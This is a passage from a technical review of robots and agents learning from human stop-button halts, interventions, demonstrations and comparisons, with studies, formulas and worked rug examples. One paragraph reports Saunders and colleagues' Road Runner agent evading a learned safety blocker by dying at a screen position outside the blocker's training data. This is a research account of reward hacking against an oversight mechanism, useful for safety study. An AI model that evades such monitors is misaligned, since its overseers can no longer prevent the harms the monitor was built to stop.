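Of the four, the progress rule has the most direct support from human data. Teegavarapu and colleagues derived it from data on the same eight people whose corrective actions were worse than the reference policy's. All eight were familiar with operating robots remotely. Their work with the simulated arm on three tasks produced 24 runs and about 200,000 transitions (steps), about 40,000 of them under human control. The reference policy for each task also supplied value functions, which measure how good an action or a state is.

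The value of the robot's action, as a fraction of the value of the reference policy's action, was nearly the same whether people intervened or not. If people had been reacting to bad actions, it should have been lower when they took over. Recent progress better distinguished takeovers from other moments. Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a drop in value, and progress before them was lower than elsewhere for all eight participants.

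Another of their figures counts against the action-shortfall rule. Under that rule, the supervisor's action should be clearly better than the robot's when she steps in, but by the reference values it was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

To turn the finding into a simulated supervisor, the researchers searched for the single pair of k and δ values that best predicted takeovers across all people and tasks. The search chose k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, the fitted rule fires when the robot has lost substantial progress, rather than merely stalled. With the discount rate they used, value falls by 1% for every extra step to the goal, so a drop from 0.6 to 0.44 puts the robot about 30 steps further away. Losing that much in nine steps suggests something like a dropped object.

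In a prediction test, the progress rule found 61% of the real takeovers, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct, which is nearly five false alarms for every correct one. A rule based on action shortfall found 45% of takeovers, with 11% of its alarms correct, and random guessing at the human rate scored 8% on both measures. The paper describes both the tuning data and the data for this test as "held-out", so the two may overlap.

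Teegavarapu and colleagues separately tested whether the simulated supervisor would lead researchers to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people supervised the training of six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs, and the team ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the exercise with simulated supervisors. The progress rule reproduced the human ranking exactly (a rank correlation of 1.0), and the action-shortfall and random rules matched it less closely.

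Six algorithms have only a 1 in 720 chance of falling into the right order at random, so the result is unlikely to be pure luck, but the test is small. Two of the six algorithms failed to learn within the time allowed with real people, so their relative order may depend on small differences. The rule's parameters also came from human data that the same group collected with the same kind of task and controls. Participants in the first study stepped in when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

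A further problem for learning from halts is that these people could steer the robot with a controller. Someone who can steer has a good reason to take over from a stuck robot, because she can finish the job, but someone with only a stop button gains little by stopping a robot that is getting nowhere. I expect bare halts to cluster more around danger and less around stalling, though the data from the eight participants can't settle that.

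*UniIntervene++* describes an earlier automated system, UniIntervene, that uses a similar trigger. It activates a recovery policy when the robot's estimated value keeps falling.

### Late halts and the wrong step

Whatever prompts a halt, the supervisor needs time to notice it and press stop. Suppose the robot turns onto the rug at step 3. A supervisor who reacted instantly would stop it before step 4, but this one is two steps late. The last two columns show how a learner might divide blame for the halt among the steps.

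| Step | What the robot does | Blame the last step | Blame the last three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rolls along the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Rolls along the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Turns onto the rug | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Slows down | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | Steers back off the rug | 1 | 1/3 |
| | *The halt arrives* | | |

A learner that attributes the halt to the last step picks the step in which the robot was correcting its mistake. The two-option formula does no better, because it attributes the halt to what the robot was about to do, which was continue along the bare floor. Working out which step was responsible for the halt is called the credit assignment problem.

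Luo and colleagues assign their penalty of −1 to the single step before an intervention. Reinforcement learning then passes some of the penalty back to earlier steps, so the turn onto the rug receives part of it, but the steering correction still receives the full penalty.

Zhu and colleagues give several reasons why a supervisor may intervene late. She may be distracted, or unable to see a small error until it has grown. As the robot improves, she may also trust it to recover on its own. In their driving experiments, human experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes let a mistake develop, hoping the car would correct itself. A late takeover can teach the wrong lesson even when it prevents an accident. If the supervisor takes over just before a drifting vehicle hits a tree, the vehicle learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road.

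One experiment measured the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid on takeovers from a simulated expert. The datasets were the same size and differed only in how late the expert stepped in. An algorithm that copies the expert's corrections scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

Blaming a whole window of steps instead, as in the last column of the table, catches the turn onto the rug but also penalises two harmless steps, and longer delays need longer windows. When Zhu and colleagues adapted an earlier method, EIL, to mark all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, it performed poorly, and some of those steps were presumably fine.

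Their own method learns a cost for each step by comparing whole segments. Take a segment A that ended in an intervention and a segment B that did not. The method assumes that A cost more, and models the probability of that ordering as

P(A costs more than B) = exp(C_A) / [exp(C_A) + exp(C_B)],

where C_A and C_B are the learned costs of the steps in each segment, added up. Training minimises −ln P over many such pairs, which raises the cost of the steps in A and lowers the cost of the steps in B.

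At first this spreads the blame evenly across A, just as a window does. The comparisons then narrow it down, because any step that appears in both segments cancels. Suppose A consists of turning onto the rug, slowing down and steering away. On another day the robot rolls straight on, slows down and steers away from a chair, and the supervisor stays silent. If the last two steps are the same in both segments,

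C_A − C_B = cost(turning onto the rug) − cost(rolling straight on),

so only the turn onto the rug becomes more expensive. This depends on the robot having slowed down and steered away at some other time without a halt. If it only ever does those things after touching the rug, the comparisons can't separate them from the mistake.

The method also has to allow for supervisors who are more tolerant at some times than at others. A halt from a tolerant supervisor is a safe guide, because the total cost must have passed a high threshold. Silence from a tolerant supervisor is not, because the segment might have cost more than one that an alert supervisor would have stopped. The method therefore compares A with B only if α_A is at least as large as α_B. In that case

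total cost of A > α_A ≥ α_B ≥ total cost of B,

and the ordering is guaranteed if the trigger model is right.

People can't report α as a number, so Zhu and colleagues asked their experts to rate each intervention in hindsight on a four-point scale. A 1 meant that the agent had made a minor mistake, and a 2 meant that it had made a significant one, such as an error that would lead to a crash within ten steps. A 3 meant that only immediate action could save the agent, and a 4 meant that it had crashed or that the expert had taken over too late.

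In a simulated motorway task with human experts, 34% of the resulting policy's runs ended in a crash or another serious violation, such as leaving the road, compared with 85% for the algorithm that copies corrections and 100% for the adapted EIL. The gains were smaller on a roundabout (24%, against 30% for EIL) and at a junction (40%, against 44%). The motorway task had over 2,200 interventions, the most of any experiment, and so provided the most feedback to learn from.

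Besides training the cost function on segment comparisons, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions and trained the function to assign a cost equal to the size of the noise. Without this extra training, 99% of the motorway runs ended in a crash or violation. Replacing the experts' delay labels with rough ones raised the rate of crashes and violations from 34% to 58%.

Treating delay as tolerance is a weakness of the model, because a slow supervisor who cares a great deal about the rug may stop the agent at the same moment as a quick one who hardly minds. Both would get a high α. The hindsight labels help only if people can recognise that they were late.

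### How people interrupt software agents

People now stop software agents far more often than they stop robot arms, and two studies from 2026 measured when and why. The larger, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A user gives Claude Code a task and can interrupt at any time while it works by itself. Each stretch of work is called a turn, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

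Experienced users interrupt more than beginners. People with around 10 sessions interrupted in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th session, compared with roughly 20% among newer users. Anthropic suggests that beginners have little left to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

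An agent that looked only at interruption rates would infer that experienced users are harder to please, or that it works worse for them, when they may just supervise differently from beginners. Silence during an action also has a different meaning in each group, because a beginner has usually approved the action explicitly beforehand, while an experienced user may only have been reading something else.

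Users also interrupted more often on complex tasks. The agent's own pauses to ask for clarification rose even faster, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users stopped it. This affects how to interpret a halt, because the user decides whether to interrupt after the agent has already had a chance to ask.

Anthropic also classified the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

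| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The second reason partly resembles stalled progress, which suggests that people do stop agents that are getting nowhere, at least when they can type a new instruction straight afterwards. The last three reasons make up 19% of interruptions, and the agent need not have done anything wrong in any of them. A reward learner that counted those interruptions as evidence against the agent's latest action would be mistaken nearly a fifth of the time. The shares are approximate because Claude classified the interruptions and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by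 hand. They also come from a single product that people use mostly for programming.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each completed 20 tasks on real websites, such as finding a flight within a budget, with an agent that they could pause or override. Some stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was repeating itself. Others stepped in because it had ignored a requirement, or because they had left one out. For example, participants did not notice that they cared about the brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. Some took over because the agent couldn't cope with a captcha or a drop-down menu. Others stopped it in advance to prevent a mistake that they might not be able to undo, particularly when it had failed at the same task before.

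The models in which the supervisor looks ahead fit that last group, and the stalled-progress model fits the people who broke a loop. None of the four models fits the toothpaste case well, because they all assume that the supervisor knows what she wants before the agent acts.

The participants also differed in how they supervised. Guo and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how often they intervened, how much of the task they did themselves, how late they stepped in and whether they gave control back. Hands-off users hardly ever intervened. Collaborative users made short, early corrections and returned control. Hands-on users intervened often and passed control back and forth with the agent. A fourth group stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. Because hands-off users intervene so rarely, their interventions are probably more serious than those of hands-on users.

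Guo and colleagues found it difficult to predict when a user would intervene. They asked language models to judge at each step whether the user was about to step in, and scored them with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of interventions found. Predicting an intervention at every step scores 0.257. GPT-4o scored 0.198, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.286, and the best model, which they had trained on their own data, scored 0.302. The off-the-shelf models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test set had only 251 steps, about 37 of them interventions. But the screen and the history of actions may not contain enough information to predict when a particular person will intervene.

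Users can also change their minds halfway through a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on interruptions in which the user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement. The agent can learn from such a halt about what the user wants from now on, but it shouldn't conclude that its earlier steps were wrong, since they may have been right when it took them.

A halt likelihood can include a background rate to account for halts made for unrelated reasons. Suppose the supervisor at the rug stops the robot on 5% of approaches for reasons unrelated to the rug, and otherwise follows the two-option formula with β = 1. A halt then has probability 0.887 under "severe" and 0.163 under "mild", and it raises the robot's belief in "severe" to 0.845 instead of 0.881. The correction is small for one halt, but it matters more when the robot assumes the supervisor almost never makes mistakes,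 because it would otherwise treat every unrelated halt as strong evidence about the rug.

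## Choosing between halts, demonstrations and preference comparisons

Besides using halts, a designer could learn what a supervisor wants by asking her for a demonstration, in which she performs the task herself, or a preference comparison, in which she picks the better of two trajectories. The table compares the three signals.

| | Halt | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses among | Pressing the button or letting the robot carry on | Every trajectory she could have performed | The two trajectories on the screen |
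| A flawless answer rules out | Reward functions that rank carrying on above standing still | Reward functions that rank any other available trajectory higher | Reward functions that rank the rejected trajectory higher |
| Effort | One press, but she has to keep watching | She has to operate the robot | She watches two clips and answers |
| Risk while collecting it | The robot has to head towards something she would stop | She may make mistakes at the controls | None, if the clips are recordings or simulations |
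| Does she mean to teach? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

The robot chooses the options in a preference comparison, so it knows what they were, but for halts and demonstrations it has to assume them. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because an assumed set can include thousands of options, which makes a single demonstration evidence that the person prefers it to all the others, but the robot may be wrong about what was in the set.

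Demonstrations usually take the most effort. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that people find robot arms with many joints hard to steer. They also cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Even a competent demonstration may therefore show how someone does the task rather than how they want the robot to do it.

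Jeon and colleagues also separate feedback people give on purpose from information they leak, and put halts in the second group. A supervisor who stops the robot to save the rug isn't trying to tell it anything, so she has no reason to exaggerate. She may have one once she knows the robot learns from halts. If she starts pressing the button early to teach the robot, and it treats each press as a choice between two outcomes, it will overestimate how much she minds damage to the rug.

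### Which reward functions survive

Jeon and colleagues use a grid floor with a rug to illustrate what each kind of answer rules out. They assume a flawless supervisor, so each answer eliminates the candidate reward functions that contradict it. Their comparison rules out candidates in which going onto the rug is good, but it reveals nothing about the goal, because both trajectories end there. Their demonstration rules out those candidates too, along with any in which reaching the goal is bad, because the supervisor could have shown a path that never reached it. It also rules out candidates in which dirtying the rug is good, because she could have shown a path that grazed the rug's edge.

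A halt gives one inequality, as a comparison does, but between a different pair of trajectories. The next table applies the same rule to four candidates, leaving out the dirt. In the comparison and the demonstration, the supervisor favours a route to the goal that goes round the rug. In the halt, she stops a robot that was about to cross the rug and reach the goal.

| Worth of going onto the rug | Worth of reaching the goal | After the comparison | After the demonstration | After the halt |
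|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +1 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| −1 | +3 | Survives | Survives | Deleted |
| −1 | −1 | Survives | Deleted | Survives |
| +1 | −3 | Deleted | Deleted | Survives |

Only the halt distinguishes the first two candidates, because only the halt shows how the supervisor weighs damage to the rug against losing the delivery. The demonstration and the preference comparison show that she prefers the rug clean when she can have the delivery as well. But the halt doesn't rule out two candidates in which she doesn't want the parcel to arrive, and in one of those she likes having the robot on the rug. A designer who knows that she wants parcels delivered can exclude both in the prior. Otherwise, the robot needs another signal to rule them out.

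### Expected information gain

To decide which signal to seek, the robot has to estimate how much it will learn before it gets the answer. The usual measure is expected information gain. It relies on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when it has two equally likely hypotheses. The expected information gain is the average fall in entropy:

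EIG = H(r) − Σ P(c) · H(r | c),

where the sum runs over the answers c that the supervisor might give. Bıyık and colleagues also write it in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

EIG = H(c) − Σ P(r) · H(c | r).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew what she valued, which comes from her inconsistency. A good question is therefore one that the supervisor can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge that asks whether its owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range in half, but no one could answer it reliably. They also prove that an earlier method, volume removal, can score a useless question that shows the same trajectory twice as highly as a good one, because it favors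 questions whose answers are equally likely, whether or not those answers depend on what the person wants.

In the delivery example, suppose the robot can also take a detour round the rug, worth 1.5 in total under both "severe" and "mild". The robot starts with even odds on the two hypotheses, and β is 1. Before the supervisor responds to an attempted crossing, the robot gives a halt a 50% chance, so H(c) is 1 bit. If it knew which hypothesis was true, it could predict her response with 88% confidence, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The halt-or-continue choice is therefore expected to yield 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. The table gives the expected gain for each signal at three levels of reliability.

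| Signal | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or continue, when the robot plans to cross | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Comparison of crossing with the detour | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Demonstration: crossing, detour or standing still | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The halt does best because crossing and standing still rank in opposite order under the two hypotheses, with a difference of 2 each way. The order of crossing and the detour also reverses, but under "mild" crossing is better by only 0.5, so a supervisor who doesn't much mind about the rug will still pick the detour 38% of the time. Choosing the detour therefore raises the robot's belief in "severe" only to 0.72. In the demonstration, taking the detour and standing still both raise the belief to 0.70, because each is worth the same under both hypotheses and the only evidence is that the supervisor didn't cross.

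The supervisor would provide the same 0.47 bits without a button if the robot showed her clips of the crossing and of standing still and asked her to choose between them. If she chose more carefully than she presses the button, with β = 2, her choice would provide 0.87 bits.

A halt can also be nearly uninformative, because its value depends on the robot's plan. If the robot plans to take the detour, the supervisor will stop it by mistake 18% of the time under either hypothesis, so the robot will learn nothing from a halt or from silence. If it plans to clip one corner of the rug, at a tenth of the usual penalty, she will stop it 7.6% of the time under "severe" and 5.2% under "mild", so her response yields only 0.002 bits.

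So to get an informative halt, a robot has to plan something that the supervisor may well want to stop, and at β = 1 she will fail to stop a harmful crossing about one time in eight. Ghosal and colleagues assume that she can see the whole planned trajectory. Under that assumption, the robot could more safely show her the plan before moving and ask where she would end it. This removes the danger to the rug, but it turns the halt into another question that takes up her time.

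### How the person's reliability changes the ranking

A demonstration seems to be the most informative signal, because the person chooses from so many options. Suppose there are eight routes, each the best under a different one of eight equally likely hypotheses. A flawless demonstration then identifies the right hypothesis and yields 3 bits of information. A comparison of two trajectories yields at most 1 bit, as does a halt in the two-option model.

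Ghosal and colleagues found that this advantage depends on how reliable the person is. In simulated grid worlds, they gave the person the same β for demonstrations, comparisons and halts, and calculated how much information the best query of each type provided. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low.

They explain the reversal with a small artificial problem. The supervisor cares about one of N possible things, and the robot doesn't know which, or whether she likes or dislikes it. For each of the N things, there are two bold options that reveal a lot about her wishes and a larger number of cautious ones that reveal less. When β is low, her demonstrations are often cautious or irrelevant, whereas a comparison can offer her only the two bold options. But the robot has to guess which of the N things to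 ask about, and if it guesses wrong, she has no preference between the options. Which effect is larger depends on N, on the number of cautious options and on β. In the case they plotted, demonstrations became better than comparisons once β rose above about 1.

When N is 1, the robot can't ask about the wrong thing, and comparisons do best at every β. The rug example resembles this case because the only unknown is how much the supervisor minds the crossing. This is why the comparison's gain is never smaller than the demonstration's in the table of gains.

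A person is probably more reliable with some signals than with others. Ghosal and colleagues simulated someone with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for halts. The robot could request a demonstration from a starting point of its choice, a comparison of any two trajectories, or a halt along any trajectory, and it picked the query with the highest expected information gain. It used β both to choose the query and to interpret the answer. The researchers tested all four combinations of using the true values or a default of 1 at each step.

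Using the true values to choose the query made a large difference. A robot that uses the default of 1 throughout doesn't account for the fact that this person's demonstrations are nearly random and her comparisons are excellent. Using the default to interpret the answers mattered less, because 1 is too low for comparisons, so the robot only learned more cautiously than it could have.

In the reverse case, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for halts, and the robot's default was 10 for everything. Even with the wrong values, the robot correctly asked mostly for demonstrations, but it trusted them far too much. This time the value it used to interpret the answers mattered more.

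A study with seven people had a similar result. A robot that chose between demonstrations and comparisons did significantly better with a β estimated from each person's other answers than with a default of 1. Participants had unlimited time to answer comparisons, but they gave demonstrations by steering a dot with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the dot kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. The study didn't collect halts, so the evidence about how halts compare with the other signals comes from simulated people.

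### Whether demonstrations should come first

Jeon and colleagues had earlier found that demonstrations are best early on, when the robot knows little, and that comparisons are better later for fine-tuning. Their robot learned how a simulated person valued the colours of a grid's squares. In each of ten rounds, it chose the demonstration or comparison it expected to leave the fewest candidate reward functions. Demonstrations removed many candidates at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons took longer but eventually removed more. A robot that could use both ended with a lower loss than one with demonstrations alone, and reached that loss in fewer rounds than one with comparisons alone.

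This doesn't contradict the later results, because the simulated person in that experiment never made a mistake. Both papers favour starting with demonstrations when the person's β is very high. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that starting with demonstrations is not a reliable general rule, and a designer whose users struggle with the controls would do better to start with comparisons.

Bıyık and colleagues give a different argument for putting demonstrations first, which assumes that the robot will collect both demonstrations and answers to its questions. The robot doesn't choose what a demonstration will cover, so the demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes. But the robot does choose its questions, and it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstration. They prove from this that asking questions after demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them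 before. The argument is sound for one question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning the later ones, and picking the best question at each step doesn't always produce the best series.

They add that the same reasoning applies to passive and active sources of feedback in general. If a robot has a log of halts from its ordinary work, it should learn from the log before it asks a person any questions.

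### Choosing the format during learning

A robot that selects queries only by information gain ignores the person's time and may ask for feedback she won't give. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) accounts for both. The robot in that paper knows how to do its task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way. It has estimates of how much effort each feedback format takes and how likely the person is to reply in that format.

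The robot first groups similar situations, such as bare floor, a vase on carpet and a vase on a hard floor, and asks more questions in the groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then scores each feedback format. A format scores higher the more likely the person is to reply, and lower if replying takes more effort or if the robot's model still disagrees with the feedback after learning from that format. Formats that the robot has seldom used get a bonus, so it doesn't settle on one too early.

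In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects about as well as the alternatives or better, including one that chose formats by the method of Ghosal and colleagues. When the robot could use only one format, corrections needed the least feedback, but the person had to watch the robot constantly. The best order for combining formats varied between tasks. Comparing the robot's actions with demonstrated ones before asking for corrections helped in a box-pushing task, but the opposite order worked better in the vase task.

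The method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows the person's costs and habits. Anand and Saisubramanian haven't tested it with people, and their feedback formats don't include bare halts. But their approval format shares a limitation with halts. If the person disapproves of an action without saying how bad it is, the robot records it as severe, so it can't tell a vase broken on carpet from one broken on a hard floor.

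Another approach is to ask about whatever earlier feedback left unclear. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people can attend to only so much while teaching, so their input captures some features of the task better than others. The robot therefore directs its comparisons at the neglected features and explains to the person which features to look at. In simulation, this targeting beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped significantly, and each helped more when combined with the other.

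A preference comparison seems well suited to following up a halt whose cause is unclear. If a supervisor stops a robot at a rug, the robot could then show her a crossing with clean wheels beside one with muddy wheels and ask her to attend to the wheels. The halt would have prevented the damage, and the comparison would help identify why she stopped the robot.

### Deciding when the robot has enough feedback

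Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information gain and let the robot stop asking when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. In the rug example, comparing the crossing with the detour is expected to yield 0.34 bits at the start but only 0.19 after one halt. If the penalty is 0.25 bits, the robot should ask before the halt but not after it.

But information gain can be a poor guide to which feedback will help the robot most. Suppose the robot will make many more deliveries, choosing between crossing and the detour each time. At even odds it takes the detour, which is worth 1.5, while crossing is worth 0 on average. It should switch to crossing only if its belief in "severe" falls below 0.125. One silence lowers that belief to 0.119, which makes crossing worth 1.52, only 0.02 more than the detour. If the supervisor instead picks the crossing in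 a comparison with the detour, the belief falls to 0.045 and crossing becomes worth 1.82. Averaged over the possible answers, the halt-or-continue choice raises the expected value of each later delivery by 0.01, and the comparison raises it by 0.10. The comparison yields less information but is about nine times as useful, because it bears directly on the robot's choice of route.

*Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, used larger simulations to compare two ways for a robot to judge whether it has received enough feedback. One measures how far the entropy of its belief about the reward function has fallen. The other measures regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on what it has learned instead of the true reward function. The robot can't calculate its regret directly, so it samples reward functions from its posterior and works out what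 it would lose under each. It stops when the loss is small in a high enough share of the samples, such as 95%. The regret test was more accurate for all four kinds of feedback in the study, again because a robot can behave well while still unsure about many details of the reward function.

Halts did worst by almost every measure. In a tiny grid world, they left the widest range of possible reward functions, followed by demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. In a larger learning experiment, the robot's estimated worst-case regret fell almost to zero after four demonstrations, and corrections reduced it faster than comparisons did. With 40 halts, the estimate fluctuated without settling. Two tests for whether the robot had received enough feedback were also unreliable for halts. The test based on regret had an F1 score of 0.05, and a simpler one, based on whether the robot's behaviour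 had stopped changing, scored 0.07.

Demonstrations ranked third in the first experiment but first in the second. The theory behind the first ranking assumes the robot receives every possible comparison, which is enough to order all trajectories, while the learner in the second experiment received only 40. Larian and colleagues also point out that every halt is a kind of comparison, between a trajectory and a shortened version of it. If halts and comparisons are equally reliable, the best available comparison is therefore always at least as informative as the best halt.

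These experiments probably understate the value of a well-timed halt, since the robot wasn't choosing plans that would make the halts informative. They also don't measure how little effort a halt takes or how much damage it prevents, which are the two main advantages of a stop button. In many buildings the supervisor will already be standing near the button, so the designer mostly has to decide what other feedback to collect.

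| Situation | Signal to prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would do serious harm and someone is already watching | Halts | The press prevents the harm and takes almost no extra effort |
| The robot knows little, and the person does the task well | Demonstrations | One answer can rule out many reward functions |
| The controls are awkward or the person is erratic with them | Comparisons | The person judges finished trajectories and has time to think |
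| The robot is choosing between two specific plans | A comparison of those plans | The answer bears directly on the decision |
| A halt has several plausible causes | A comparison that varies one cause | The halt alone can't separate them |
| The robot's plan is safe under every remaining hypothesis | No further feedback | More certainty wouldn't change what the robot does |

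## Training an agent to avoid halts, and what that leaves open

Many systems use halts only as penalties, with no halt likelihood and no belief about rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the designer hopes that a policy that avoids halts will also do the task.

### Vetoes and penalties in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without causing a single catastrophe. A person watched the agent play an Atari game at reduced speed and checked each action before it reached the game. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the person blocked it, substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty in place of the usual reward. This veto is milder than a halt because the game continues. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained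 an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's vetoes, and it replaced the person for the rest of the training.

The researchers themselves defined what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Agents with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, whereas agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

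In Road Runner, an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, so it is rewarded for getting past the Blocker. An early version of the Blocker prevented these deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and let the Coyote kill it there, in a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

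For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but faced no veto. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, yet the agent never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on newer data. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. When they switched off learning, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game, and to zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action.

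In these experiments, the agent could avoid every catastrophe at the last moment. A heavy vehicle approaching a wall may need to brake much earlier. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) address this by giving the agent a learned model of its surroundings. Before each action, the agent simulates several steps ahead, and a blocker rates the danger of the simulated states. If the predicted danger is too high, a planner chooses a different action. The penalty also increases with the predicted danger, so it begins before the agent reaches the point where a person would step in.

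### Halts that end the run

Pressing a stop button usually ends the attempt, and *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses this to speed up learning. The agent receives an ordinary task reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If it leaves a permitted set of states, an emergency stop ends the run and the agent earns nothing more, the harshest penalty possible on that scale. A supervisor can define the permitted set implicitly by pressing the button, or a program can build it from recordings of an expert.

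They prove that if the permitted set includes every state the expert ever visits, the best policy under these stops earns at least as much as the expert does. If the set leaves out some of those states, the shortfall is at most

H · Σ h(s),

where H is the number of steps in a run, h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s during a run, and the sum covers the omitted states. For example, if a run has 100 steps and the omitted probabilities add up to 0.01, the agent loses at most 1 point out of a possible 100.

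In a slippery grid world, the researchers forbade the half of the states that the expert visited least. The agents learned much faster, and their final performance was only slightly worse. In another task, an agent had to balance a pendulum upright. The agent trained without stops at first spun the pendulum as fast as it could, while the agent trained with stops soon learned to keep the speed down.

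The guarantee relies on the task reward to make the agent move, because the stops only mark where it may not go. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that an agent that never leaves its starting position will never trigger a stop, because the expert started there too. They suggest making the permitted set depend on time, so that the starting position is no longer permitted after a few steps. Another option is to end the run once the agent has visited a state more often than the expert did. Both require a record of how long the expert took, which a supervisor who only presses a stop button doesn't provide.

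### Halts as constraints

EIL, the method introduced in *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), also learns from the times when the supervisor does not step in. It constrains the learner's estimate of value so that behaviour she allowed counts as good enough and behaviour that made her step in does not. It also uses the actions she takes once she has control. In real and simulated driving tasks, a car learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. Zhu and colleagues later adapted EIL for their tests of delayed takeovers.

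Korkmaz and Bıyık object that methods of this type use silence without modelling why the supervisor stayed silent. The learner applies the same constraint whether she approved or was distracted.

In Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows the reward for its task but not which states are dangerous. It treats each stop as evidence about a hidden cost c, and assumes that the supervisor stops it in state s with probability

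P(stop | s) = 1 − exp(−α · E[Σ γᵗ · c(s_t, a_t)]).

The expression in square brackets is the danger ahead if the agent keeps to its policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to more distant danger, and α sets how cautious the supervisor is. Suppose the only danger ahead has size 2 and is five steps away, and α is 1. The supervisor then stops the agent 48% of the time if γ = 0.8 and 84% of the time if γ = 0.98.

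The formula gives a stop zero probability if no danger lies ahead. The agent must therefore infer some danger from every stop, even if the supervisor pressed the button because the phone rang.

Poletti and colleagues keep separate records of stops and of runs without stops, and use both to update a belief about the cost. The agent then maximises the known reward minus the estimated cost. They tested the agent in a simulated arena with a goal and five hazards. After 100 rounds with a simulated supervisor, it earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without the feedback.

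The researchers also asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent moving around the arena and to say whether and when they would stop it. For four of the videos, they compared the volunteers' answers with the formula's stopping times at several values of γ. In three of those four, at least one value of γ gave a stopping time close to the volunteers' median. This test is fairly lenient, since a different γ could provide the match in each video.

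### When halts are the only reward

RLIF, by Luo and colleagues, doesn't need a task reward. The step before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Designers can also start the agent off with a small set of demonstrations.

The advantage over imitation is clearest when the supervisor's own actions are poor. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to slam on the brakes, while a car trained to avoid interventions has an incentive to stay out of such situations. In their experiments, RLIF performed two to three times as well, on average, as the best versions of DAgger, a family of methods that copy the expert's actions in the situations the learner gets into. The difference grew as the simulated expert got worse.

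They also describe an earlier navigation system by Kahn and colleagues that is closer to learning from halts alone. It predicts where a user will stop the robot and avoids those places.

In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) penalise a driving agent for interventions, but they also give it a task reward and train it to copy what the person does after taking over. Most methods in this line of work have some source of information about the task besides interventions.

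| Method | What an intervention does | What else tells the agent about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Blocks the action and adds a penalty | The game's score |
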